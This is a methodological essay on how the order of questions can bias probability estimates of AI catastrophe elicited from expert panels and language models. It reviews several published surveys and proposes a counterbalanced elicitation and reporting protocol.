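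Noise between calls also worsens the average Brier score of single forecasts, by 0.0025 if the standard deviation is 5 percentage points and by 0.0049 if it is 7. That difference of 0.0024 is larger than the 0.0016 that separates the two orders in the example. One order could therefore score worse because its answers vary more, even if its average forecast is better. Scoring both single answers and the average of many calls would reveal this.

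A team can't score forecasts of an AI catastrophe this way while the outcome is unknown. It would have to use questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a company will report a serious AI incident this year, and assume that whichever order produces more accurate forecasts on those questions also does so for catastrophes. That assumption is easier to defend if the same order produces more accurate forecasts across several subjects and for both rare and common events.

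## Where could question order affect current estimates of AI risk?

Many published estimates of AI risk come from questionnaires that ask several related questions. For the estimates below, researchers varied the wording of some questions or the order of some answer options, but none of them seems to have published a test of question order. It is therefore unknown whether order affected these estimates, but the questionnaire designs do show which answers order could have affected and how much that would matter.

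### Asking 241 models about extinction

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each model answered in a single reply, always in this order:

1. The probability.
2. A range that it was 90% confident contained the probability.
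3. The most likely main cause if the outcome occurred.
4. A brief explanation.

The median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The main cause given was loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

Kauk shuffled the four causes for every call, so a fixed position in the list can't explain loss of control's lead. But the questions always came in the same order. Repeating the study with the questions in another order would be cheap, since all 3,330 calls cost about $35.

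A model that answers without reasoning writes its probability before it chooses a cause, but the list of causes could still affect the probability, as later questions can in a postal survey. The list's examples include bioterrorism, automated warfare and AIs that only appear to be under control. Kauk did not report asking for the probability alone.

A model that reasons before answering could settle on a cause before it settles on a probability. Kauk ran every model at each reasoning setting it offered, and the probabilities barely changed. The odds were about 5% higher without reasoning than with a medium amount, which is like giving 10.4% instead of 10%, and this difference could have been chance. The small difference is weak evidence against a large effect of considering the cause first, because reasoning changes many other things too. Kauk also didn't analyse the reasoning, so we don't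 know in what order the models considered the questions.

The explanation came last, so it is limited evidence of how the model reached the probability. Kauk found that 18% of explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and concluded that the 10% was unlikely to be an independent judgment. That conclusion is plausible, but a model can cite a survey to justify a number it reached in some other way. Asking for the explanation first might also have changed the number, as it changed many of Gemma 3 12B's choices in the housing experiment.

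Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher probabilities. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Every model answered in the same order, so an order effect that shifted all the models equally couldn't have produced this difference, but one that grew with capability could have produced some of it.

### What the survey of AI researchers randomised

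Kauk's question comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports. The survey's designers randomly assigned participants to different versions of some questions. For example, some participants gave a probability for each of three fixed years, while others gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities. The designers then fitted a curve to each participant's three pairs of years and probabilities.

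This randomisation can reveal the effect of a question's wording or format, but it doesn't test question order. The designers also kept each participant in the same format throughout to avoid confusing people. A difference between groups on a late question could therefore come from that question's format, from the answers participants had already given in the same format, or from both, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. For example, if the fixed-years group gives a probability that is 6 points lower, the question's format might account for 4 points and the earlier answers for the other 2.

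According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the surveys in this series are very similar. If question order stays the same across surveys, an order effect could distort each survey's estimates but leave the trend between surveys mostly intact. However, the 2023 survey added several questions about future AI systems and their risks, and new questions can change the answers to old ones that follow them.

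The surrounding questions also matter when Kauk compares models with researchers. The median answer to the extinction question was 5% among the 1,321 researchers who answered it and 10% among the models. The researchers answered it within a longer survey about AI, whereas each model received it in an empty conversation, so context could explain some of the gap between the medians. Context is less likely to explain why the researchers disagreed with each other much more than the models did, since the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

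### Risk with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. For each risk in their area of expertise, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

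The experts did this for two scenarios covering the next five years. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, but gave only five more than a 10% chance with mitigations. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12%.

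Saeri and colleagues describe the business-as-usual scenario first, as does MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, an online display of the results. Experts may have answered in that order too, but the published methods don't state the order of the scenarios or mention randomising it. They don't give the order of the risks either.

A fixed order could make mitigation look either more or less effective than experts really believe. Suppose an expert asked about only one scenario would give catastrophe 20% under business as usual or 10% with mitigations. When asked about both, the expert moves the second answer 3 points towards the first:

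| Order | Business as usual | With mitigations | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual first | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| Mitigations first | 17% | 10% | 7 points |

The apparent benefit is 7 points in either order, so averaging the two orders wouldn't recover the full 10 points, but comparing the first answers from each group would. Clinton's and Gore's ratings were likewise much further apart among the answers people gave first.

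Contrast would have the opposite effect. Experts who have just rated business as usual might think the second question is about how much safeguards help, and exaggerate the difference. If their second answer moved 3 points further from the first, the apparent benefit would be 13 points instead of 10.

Shifts of this size would matter for some of the study's conclusions. The five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were all at 11% or 12%, so assimilation of 3 points could have raised them above 10%. The conclusion that mitigations would help is less vulnerable to order effects. Estimated severity fell for all 24 risks, and experts are unlikely to expect sensible safeguards to make harm worse.

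The size of the reductions is harder to interpret. The largest were mostly in risks with a high chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues suggest that these risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that they had further to fall. Respondents would produce a similar pattern if they habitually cut their previous answer by the same proportion. For example, halving an estimate of 20% lowers it by 10 percentage points, while halving one of 10% lowers it by only 5.

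In the later rounds, the questionnaire already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Those rounds therefore can't be treated as independent measurements. If question order affected an answer in the first round, the effect could have persisted to the third.

All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. If they did this before rating severity, the order would resemble category-first order, and they might have rated their chosen risks as more severe to be consistent. The published methods don't specify when this question came. The two sets of answers differed in places. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity. This is some evidence against a strong pull towards consistency, but the difference could also arise because all the experts chose top concerns,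 while only those with relevant expertise rated each risk.

### The panel's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In one question, the panel was given scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents were then asked what percentage of panellists would say, at that time, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

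On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented these figures as the chances of the two scenarios. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote but have an 80% chance of winning.

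Let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, *s* the share of panellists they expect to choose that scenario if it happens, and *t* the share they expect to choose it otherwise. The expected share is

$$ps+(1-p)t.$$

The expected share is 23% if *p* is 20%, *s* is 75% and *t* is 10%, and also if *p* is 5%, *s* is 80% and *t* is 20%. Two forecasters can therefore give the same answer even if one considers rapid progress four times as likely as the other does.

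One of the report's authors defended the question, saying that it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts even if people disagree about which scenario has occurred, and that the answers could be read as probabilities that a scenario would be the best match. The pseudonymous writer titotal then explained the objection at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute changed its report and announcement to describe the figures as predicted shares. The critics were right on this point because the formula gives *p* only when everyone would choose the correct scenario.

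The dispute over what the answers mean also affects how to interpret an order effect. If reordering the questions moved the average from 23% to 19%, experts might have changed their probability of rapid progress, or only their prediction of how the panel would vote.

Other surveys show that wording and format can change answers enormously. The forum post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The report's author replied that the panel includes tests of framing and of the conditions in which people answer, with results to follow, but didn't mention question order.

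Order could also matter for the panel's later questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's post on the results doesn't give the order of the two scenarios. As with mitigation, assimilation would narrow the gap between the two estimates, and contrast would widen it.

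Small shifts matter more for the estimates for 2030, which were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. If forecasters who had just written 1% gave the slow scenario 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the slow estimate would rise by only 0.12 percentage points, but the ratio between the scenarios would fall from 12.5 to 5.

The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, and with rapid progress the median expert said 15% by 2100. This total includes AI catastrophes, so the two questions have the part-whole structure that seems especially open to order effects. The institute divided each expert's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes, and the median result was 67%. Suppose a forecaster gives AI 10% in either order, but gives all causes 12% when that question comes first and 15% after thinking about AI. AI's share would be 83% when the all-causes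 question comes first and 67% when it comes second. No published result shows whether this happens.

### When models stand in for experts

Some researchers now use models to simulate a panel of experts and compare the results with those from people. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would affect ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The experts estimated ten quantities, including the number of attackers and the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, at five levels of AI capability. The researchers list the best guess before the lower and upper limits, although the IDEA protocol they followed normally starts with the limits.

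They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the roles of five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences accumulated, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

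The human experts saw the tasks that defined all five capability levels at once, and the total risk implied by their estimates rose steadily with capability. The model's estimates sometimes implied less risk from a more capable AI, which is incoherent because the instructions said that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing all the tasks together may have biased the experts towards estimates that rose steadily. If so, the layout made their answers more coherent, but the size of each increase might partly reflect a wish to keep the estimates in a neat order. The study did not compare this layout with one that showed a single task at a time.

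Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study and two others with panels of five simulated experts. Each expert kept its conversation history, including its previous estimates, from one task to the next. They did this to match the human studies, in which people also had their earlier answers as context.

One of the other studies asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed in developing malware with help from AI at five levels of capability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8 points. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were again close to people's on probabilities, but not always on counts. At the highest capability level, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 30 for the human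 experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

Agreement of this kind can't rule out an order effect that people and models share. Let *h* and *m* be the estimates that people and a model would give if asked a question alone, and let *a* and *b* be the shifts caused by earlier questions. The difference between the observed estimates is

$$(h+a)-(m+b)=(h-m)+(a-b).$$

If both shifts are 10 points, they cancel. People and the model might both give 30% when asked the question alone and 40% after the earlier tasks. They would agree in either case, so comparing them would not show the shift.

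In the malware study, question order could plausibly have shifted people's and models' estimates in the same way. The instructions gave a 25% chance of success without AI, and each harder task implied a more capable AI. If the tasks ran from easiest to hardest, people and models might both have started just above 25% and added a few points for each harder task. Both could have given different estimates if the hardest task had come first.

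Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models' accuracy on cybersecurity benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted the success rates of AI agents with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points. This is better evidence of accuracy than agreement with people, because the correct answers are known. But they describe keeping the conversation history only for the comparisons with human studies, so the benchmark results are probably weak evidence of how earlier answers affect later ones.

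The reasons that people and models write down also don't show how much earlier answers influenced later ones. In the ransomware study, values from previous steps appeared in 4.1% of the human experts' written reasons, about 8% of GPT-5.1's and 1% of Opus 4.1's. Earlier answers may have had more influence than these low figures suggest, because written reasons can omit a great deal. For one question, the instructions listed an average ransom payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. With Opus 4.1, this choice appeared only in the reasoning before its answers, not in the reasons it gave for them.

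Lorenz and Fritz traced that gap to an ambiguous question. When they reworded it and asked it again, every simulated expert's estimate for the lowest capability level was within 6% of $550,000. They also point out that a researcher can keep the conversation history between questions, which makes related estimates more coherent, or erase it, which makes each estimate independent of earlier answers. They don't report asking the same questions with and without the history.

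## How should questions be ordered when eliciting risk estimates?

Teams estimating AI risk have no agreed standard to follow. The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what those methods are. Advice about question order mostly has to rest on logic or analogy, because few experiments have varied the order and measured the effect on probability estimates.

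### Separate calls or a kept history?

One reason to ask each question in a separate call is that the model can't see its earlier answers. There is also some direct evidence for this approach. *JevBench* (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of writing text. Nineteen models process each question on its own, and their answers didn't depend on the other questions in the request. Two others, OpenThai-SystemOne and Bespoke-Nimble-9B, read the questions together. Reversing the question order left their answers unchanged in only 13% and 4% of tests, respectively.

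OpenThai-SystemOne processes each question with only the earlier ones as context, so adding questions at the end never changed its previous answers. Bespoke-Nimble-9B processes the whole list for every answer, so later questions can still affect the answer to the first one, as they can in a postal survey. Both models' probabilities are token probabilities, and a forecast that a model writes out might shift by a different amount.

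*Judged in Company* (2026) found a similar effect in grading, where language models judged many items in one prompt. Swapping in another batch's verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping in another batch's texts changed 9% to 26%. If risk estimates behave the same way, hiding the earlier answers but leaving the earlier questions visible would remove only part of the influence.

The drawback of separate calls is that the answers may not fit together. As *GLiDE* (2026) points out, separate questions give a probability for each event but don't show how the events are related. If a model gives a major AI accident 40% and catastrophic harm 12% in separate calls, multiplying them gives a 4.8% chance of both. The forecaster in the earlier example gave the same two probabilities but put the chance of both at 10%, because an accident made catastrophe more likely.

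Separate calls can also produce contradictions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models about statements such as "Tomasz drives a truck" and "Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club". The longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. Gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the longer statement 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the shorter one, when they judged the two in separate calls than when they judged them together. Seeing the statements side by side probably makes the rule easier to notice.

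Estimates from a single call can be coherent and still all be wrong in the same direction. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) had models estimate a probability for each of 80 recorded sessions involving a product. Asking for all 80 in one call gave less accurate estimates for the product as a whole than making 80 separate calls. In one of the two datasets, 11% to 30% of the difference between the methods was a single shift shared by all the estimates in a call and unrelated to the product's real rate. By analogy, a team that asks about 24 risks in one conversation might get 24 estimates that all lean the same way, and averaging them wouldn't remove the shared error.

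A reasonable compromise is to ask for the most important probability in a separate call and to ask for related probabilities together when they have to satisfy a constraint. Keeping the history also makes sense when the aim is to imitate a human panel, as in *Scalable Delphi*.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

Suppose a team asks a model, in five separate calls, how likely it is that the worst AI incident of the next five years will be negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. The answers are 35%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 10%. They sum to 115%, but should sum to 100% because exactly one level must apply. The usual fix is to divide each answer by 1.15, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 8.7%.

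Rescaling makes the set coherent but assumes that every answer was too high by the same proportion. The model's 15% for "severe" might instead be its estimate for "severe or worse", in which case it already includes the 10% for catastrophe, and severe harm alone should get 5%. Rescaling makes sense only after correcting that mistake, which lowers the sum to 105%.

| Level | Separate answers | Rescaled | "Severe" corrected, then rescaled |
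|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 35% | 30.4% | 33.3% |
| Minor | 30% | 26.1% | 28.6% |
| Substantial | 25% | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| Severe | 15% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Catastrophic | 10% | 8.7% | 9.5% |

Both repaired sets sum to 100%, apart from rounding, but the probability of severe harm is nearly three times as high in one as in the other. The five numbers alone are not enough to determine which set is right. Rescaling also leaves a set unchanged if it already sums to 100%, however bad its estimates are.

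In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how much disagreement remains after rescaling. They gave a decision model called Jev 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked about every label separately. The three probabilities summed to 114% on average and exceeded 100% for 159 of the items. They also asked Jev to divide its probability among the three labels in a single question. For the same label, the two formats differed by an average of 9.1 points before rescaling and 9.6 points after. Rescaling helped more with the token probabilities of a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reducing the difference from 13.1 to 8.5 points. Asking about each label separately and asking for a choice among labels evidently get different judgments from a model, and rescaling can't fully reconcile them.

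When a model gives all the probabilities in one reply, the ones it writes first limit the ones it writes later, since they must add up to 100%. If it writes 35%, 30% and 25% for the three mildest levels, it has only 10% left for severe and catastrophic harm, which got 25% between them in separate calls. If it starts with catastrophe, the mildest level gets whatever is left. No experiment seems to have measured this effect for rare risks, but a team can guard against it by listing the levels from the mildest in half of the calls and from the most severe in the other half.

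The team can also let the model give probabilities that don't sum to 100% and rescale them afterwards. Jhang tested this with four models on 16 problems, each with three possible outcomes and known correct probabilities. The average error was 8.67 points when the models had to make their answers sum to 100%. When Jhang rescaled the answers instead, the error was 7.40 points if the models gave all three in one call and 6.96 if they gave each in a separate call. The improvement from dropping the requirement was small and only just significant. Separate calls gave no clear further gain, so the cheaper single call may be good enough when a team needs the whole distribution.

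### The most important probability should usually come first

This recommendation rests mainly on logic. When a model receives questions in successive turns, its first answer can't depend on later questions or answers. That answer is therefore equivalent to one from a separate call, and the team can ask more questions without affecting it. People remember their earlier answers, so a human panel has no equivalent of a separate call, but putting a question on the first page comes close if respondents can't look ahead or go back.

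The experiments on best guesses and on inflation forecasts had opposite results, so the direct evidence on accuracy doesn't favour one position. The IDEA and Sheffield protocols put the limits before the best guess, and a team can follow that order for each quantity while still choosing which quantity to elicit first. For example, it could elicit the limits and best guess for catastrophic harm before asking anything about accidents, causes or safeguards.

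The strongest argument for asking for the probability last is that earlier questions make people think. A team that believes this can ask for the probability at the start, invite a revision at the end, and publish both numbers. The revision won't be independent of the first answer, but the other questions won't have influenced that first answer. The difference between the two shows how much the questionnaire changed people's estimates when they were free to keep them.

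### Category and reasons

A team that asks for a probability for every severity level doesn't need to ask which level is most likely, because it can read that from the distribution. If it must ask anyway, perhaps to compare results with an older survey, there is a logical case for asking after the probabilities. The experimental evidence comes only from analogous tasks, and some of it favors the opposite order. The quiz experiments mostly found that people who chose an answer first were less overconfident. Similarly, in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models' confidence was usually slightly better calibrated when they stated it after answering rather than before, especially in mathematics.

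That finding probably doesn't carry over to severity levels. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence before an answer and confidence after it are estimates of different things. Before answering, a model can only estimate its chance of solving a problem of this kind, say 70%. Afterwards, it can judge the answer it produced, and 20% may be reasonable if its working contains a contradiction. The probability of catastrophe is the same quantity before and after the model names a severity level, and naming one gives the model no new work to inspect.

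When a number is about an earlier judgment, it should come after that judgment. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses this order with models that grade students' work. The reply format has numbered fields, so the model writes its score and justification before its confidence in the score. Numbered fields would also keep a model to any other order a team chose.

A sensible rule is to ask for reasons either before all the numbers or after all of them. A reason written between a category and a probability makes any order effect harder to interpret. If a model doesn't reason before it replies, a reason written after a number can't have influenced the number.

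It is unclear whether reasoning first improves forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability, using 100 real forecasting questions and four models from 2024. Asking the model to work step by step improved the Brier score by 0.011, as did asking it to start from the historical frequency of similar events, but neither improvement was significant. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one made it worse by 0.033. Unlike many current models, none of these models reasoned by default, so the results mainly show that an instruction that sounds thoughtful can make forecasts worse.

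### Fixed or counterbalanced order?

Counterbalancing lets a team measure an order effect, but averaging over the orders doesn't remove it. In the example from the start, averaging the 12% from one order and the 8% from the other gives 10%, which mixes answers that the category question couldn't have affected with answers that it may have affected.

With more questions, the average gets further from the first-place answer. Let μ be the mean answer when a question comes first and δ the average shift when anything comes before it. If a questionnaire has *k* questions and each comes first equally often, the average over all orders is

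$$\mu+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\delta.$$

With a shift of −4 points, this gives 10% for two questions and 8.8% for five. The shift averages out only if some earlier questions raise the answer as much as others lower it.

Answers to a question asked first give the cleanest comparison because no other question or answer comes before them. Respondents still read the title, instructions and definitions, so these answers aren't completely free of context, and they aren't necessarily more accurate. Using only these answers also discards data. If 200 of 400 forecasters answered the question first and the standard deviation is 15 points, the standard error rises from 0.75 to 1.06 points. That increase is worth accepting to avoid the 2-point distortion in the average.

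Averaging over question orders makes more sense when the aim is to compare many items fairly. If 240 experts each rate 24 risks, only 10 can start with each risk. Rotating the order at least prevents one risk from always coming first and another from always coming last. The team should describe the results as averages over positions and check whether the risks rank differently when they appear early than when they appear late.

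A fixed order is defensible for tracking change over time, because a constant shift leaves the trend intact, but the trend is distorted if the shift changes. Suppose an earlier question lowers the estimate by 4 points in 2026 and by only 1 point in 2028, because by then everyone has thought about the subject. The survey would show a 3-point rise in risk even if people's answers when asked the key question first had stayed the same. Switching to a new model can cause the same problem. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the old order for most respondents and asking a random minority the key question first in every round.

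A fixed order also suits small panels. If ten experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing two groups of five gives a standard error of 6.3 points, which is too large to detect a 4-point order effect. It's better to give all ten the key question first. A fixed order is unavoidable when one question depends on another, such as a request to revise an estimate after seeing other experts' answers.

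### Showing the model one piece of evidence at a time

Some methods avoid order effects by changing what the model sees. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a method that never asks the model for a forecast. (It has no connection to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.) It works as follows:

1. Historical data, or a call that contains no evidence, supplies a starting probability.
2. Each piece of evidence goes into its own call. The model sees the question and that one item, and labels how strongly the item supports each outcome.
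3. A fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods.
4. A formula combines the likelihoods with the starting probability.

For a yes/no question with two pieces of evidence, the simplest version of the formula is

$$\text{final odds}=\text{starting odds}\times L_1\times L_2,$$

where each *L* is how many times as likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose catastrophe starts at 12%, which is odds of 0.136. One report is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and another is 0.6 times as likely. The final odds are 0.164, or a probability of 14.1%. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the reports can't matter.

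Given the same evidence, the method beat an ordinary single-prompt forecast on the main score for all five models tested, by 3.6 to 18.1 points out of 100. The Brier score improved for three models and was about the same or slightly worse for the other two. In a closer analysis of some questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18.4 to 8.8 points. The method used about twice as many tokens, but giving the ordinary forecast the same starting probability and a similar token budget closed only part of the difference.

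Chen and colleagues didn't reorder the evidence for the ordinary forecasts, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from removing order effects. The formula also treats the items of evidence as independent, so a report quoted in two articles would count twice. To prevent this, the method groups items by source and keeps one from each group. Without this step, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose to 15.8 points.

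The starting probability mattered most. Without it, the gap was 21.3 points, larger than for the ordinary forecasts. This makes the method less useful for AI catastrophes, where the starting probability is what experts disagree about. It seems better suited to questions with a track record, such as how many serious AI incidents companies will report next year.

### Asking for several weighted estimates

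Another method, Jhang's format, has the model give five weighted estimates instead of one number. When asked how likely it was that the birdwatcher Tomasz drove a truck and belonged to a club, gpt-6.1-sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%. When asked for a single number, it gave 2%.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang found that the share of extreme answers was 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points lower with this format in all 15 combinations of model and settings. But the answers usually responded less to new evidence, by as much as 13.7 points. The study's everyday scenes had no correct probabilities, so the smaller response could have been an improvement or a loss.

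Jhang's later study used problems with calculable answers, which makes losses in accuracy easier to see. Some problems required Bayes' rule, while others gave the success or failure rates of two groups and required a weighted average of their success rates. The table gives the average error across four models, in percentage points.

| What the model gave | Bayes' rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
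| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after brief arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one doubled the error on the Bayes problems. It reduced the error on the weighted-average problems, but mostly because one Gemma model did very badly with a single estimate. Asking for weights made both kinds of answer worse. The request for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, because combining the same five numbers without the weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

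Asking for five weighted estimates doesn't reliably protect against the influence of earlier numbers either. When the prompt contained an irrelevant random number, Qwen3-8B's single estimates moved 95% as far as the number did on a logarithmic scale. With five weighted estimates, this fell to 34%, but for gpt-oss-120b it rose from 4% to 20%. A team might try the format as a secondary measure if a pilot gives mostly 0% and 100%, but the evidence doesn't support it as a default.

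### A protocol for a five-level severity question

Both the human and the model version begin with the same definitions, so that nobody learns what "catastrophic" means from a question that only some respondents see first:

The severity level is that of the AI incident that causes the most deaths worldwide between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031. An AI incident is an event that would not have happened without an AI system. Negligible means no incident or no deaths, minor means 1 to 99 deaths, substantial means 100 to 9,999, severe means 10,000 to 999,999, and catastrophic means 1 million or more.

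Three questions follow, in an order that varies:

- Catastrophe: What is the probability that the level will be catastrophic? Give a percentage from 0 to 100. Decimals are allowed.
- Category: Which of the five levels is most likely?
- Distribution: What is the probability of each of the five levels?

The definitions could affect the answers, for example by making a million deaths look like a normal possibility. This would happen in both orders, so comparing them can't reveal the effect. To test for it, a team with respondents to spare could give another group only the definition of "catastrophic".

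#### For a human panel

1. Randomly assign half of the panel to answer the catastrophe question first and the category question second. The other half answers them in the opposite order.
2. Within each half, list the levels from the mildest for some people and from the most severe for the others.
3. Show one question per page and don't let people go back.
4. Ask everyone for the distribution next, with a running total on the screen, and then for their reasons.
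5. If there is a discussion round, collect revised answers afterwards and store them separately.

If the standard deviation between people is 15 points, detecting a 4-point shift requires about 220 people per order, by the formula given earlier. Few expert panels are that large. Researchers with a smaller panel should ask every expert about catastrophe first, test order effects on a larger sample of other forecasters, and acknowledge that experts might react differently.

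#### For models

The team starts each conversation with an empty history and runs the different types of conversation in random order. In conversations with several turns, the team keeps each earlier question in the history as a user message and each answer as the model's message, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) did with related forecasting questions.

| Questions, in order | Conversations | Requests | Purpose |
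|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, category, distribution | 50 | 150 | First-place estimate |
| Category, catastrophe, distribution | 50 | 150 | Effect of category-first order |
| Severity of winter storms, catastrophe | 50 | 100 | Effect of any earlier category question |
| Distribution only | 50 | 50 | All five levels with no earlier answer |
| One of the other four levels only | 200 | 200 | Sum of the separate answers |

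Fifty conversations are enough to detect a shift of about 3 points if identical calls vary by 5 points, and a pilot should check the 5-point figure. Half of the conversations of each type list the levels from mildest to most severe, and the other half list them in reverse. Questions about a single level should say "exactly this level, not this level or worse". The models' probabilities don't have to sum to 100%, because the team can rescale them later. If a model can reason before replying, its reasoning setting stays the same throughout.

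The total is 650 requests per model. Testing five models with two wordings would take 6,500 requests and cost about $70 at the average price Kauk paid per call.

#### Analysis

The main estimate is the answer to the catastrophe question when it is asked first. The order effect is the mean answer when it follows the category question minus the mean answer when it is asked first. The team should calculate this difference, with a confidence interval, in both percentage points and log-odds for each model and wording before combining results. They should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter. The storm conversations are the control described earlier.

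This comparison should use the original answers, because rescaling them to sum to 100% can create an order effect by itself. Suppose catastrophe gets 10% in both orders, but the five levels sum to 100% in the first order and 125% in the second. After rescaling, catastrophe stays at 10% in the first order but falls to 8% in the second, although only the other answers changed.

The team should check coherence separately. Within each conversation, the probability given for a catastrophe should match the probability of the catastrophic level in the later distribution, and the team can count how often the two differ in each order. For the models, it can also add up the five separate answers and compare them, before and after rescaling, with the distribution from a single reply. If a large gap remains after rescaling, the estimate depends on the format, and the team should publish both numbers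 as a range instead of choosing between them.

#### What to publish

Other researchers need the full text of every message or page, including the definitions and any system prompt, in the order respondents saw it. They also need the number of answers in each order, the individual answers before rescaling, and the number of refusals and unusable replies. For models, the team should also report the exact version, the dates of the calls, and the temperature and reasoning settings. For people, it should report whether they could read ahead, go back or see their earlier answers. A team that used a single fixed order should state what it was and why they chose it. This information would have settled several open questions about existing surveys of AI risk.
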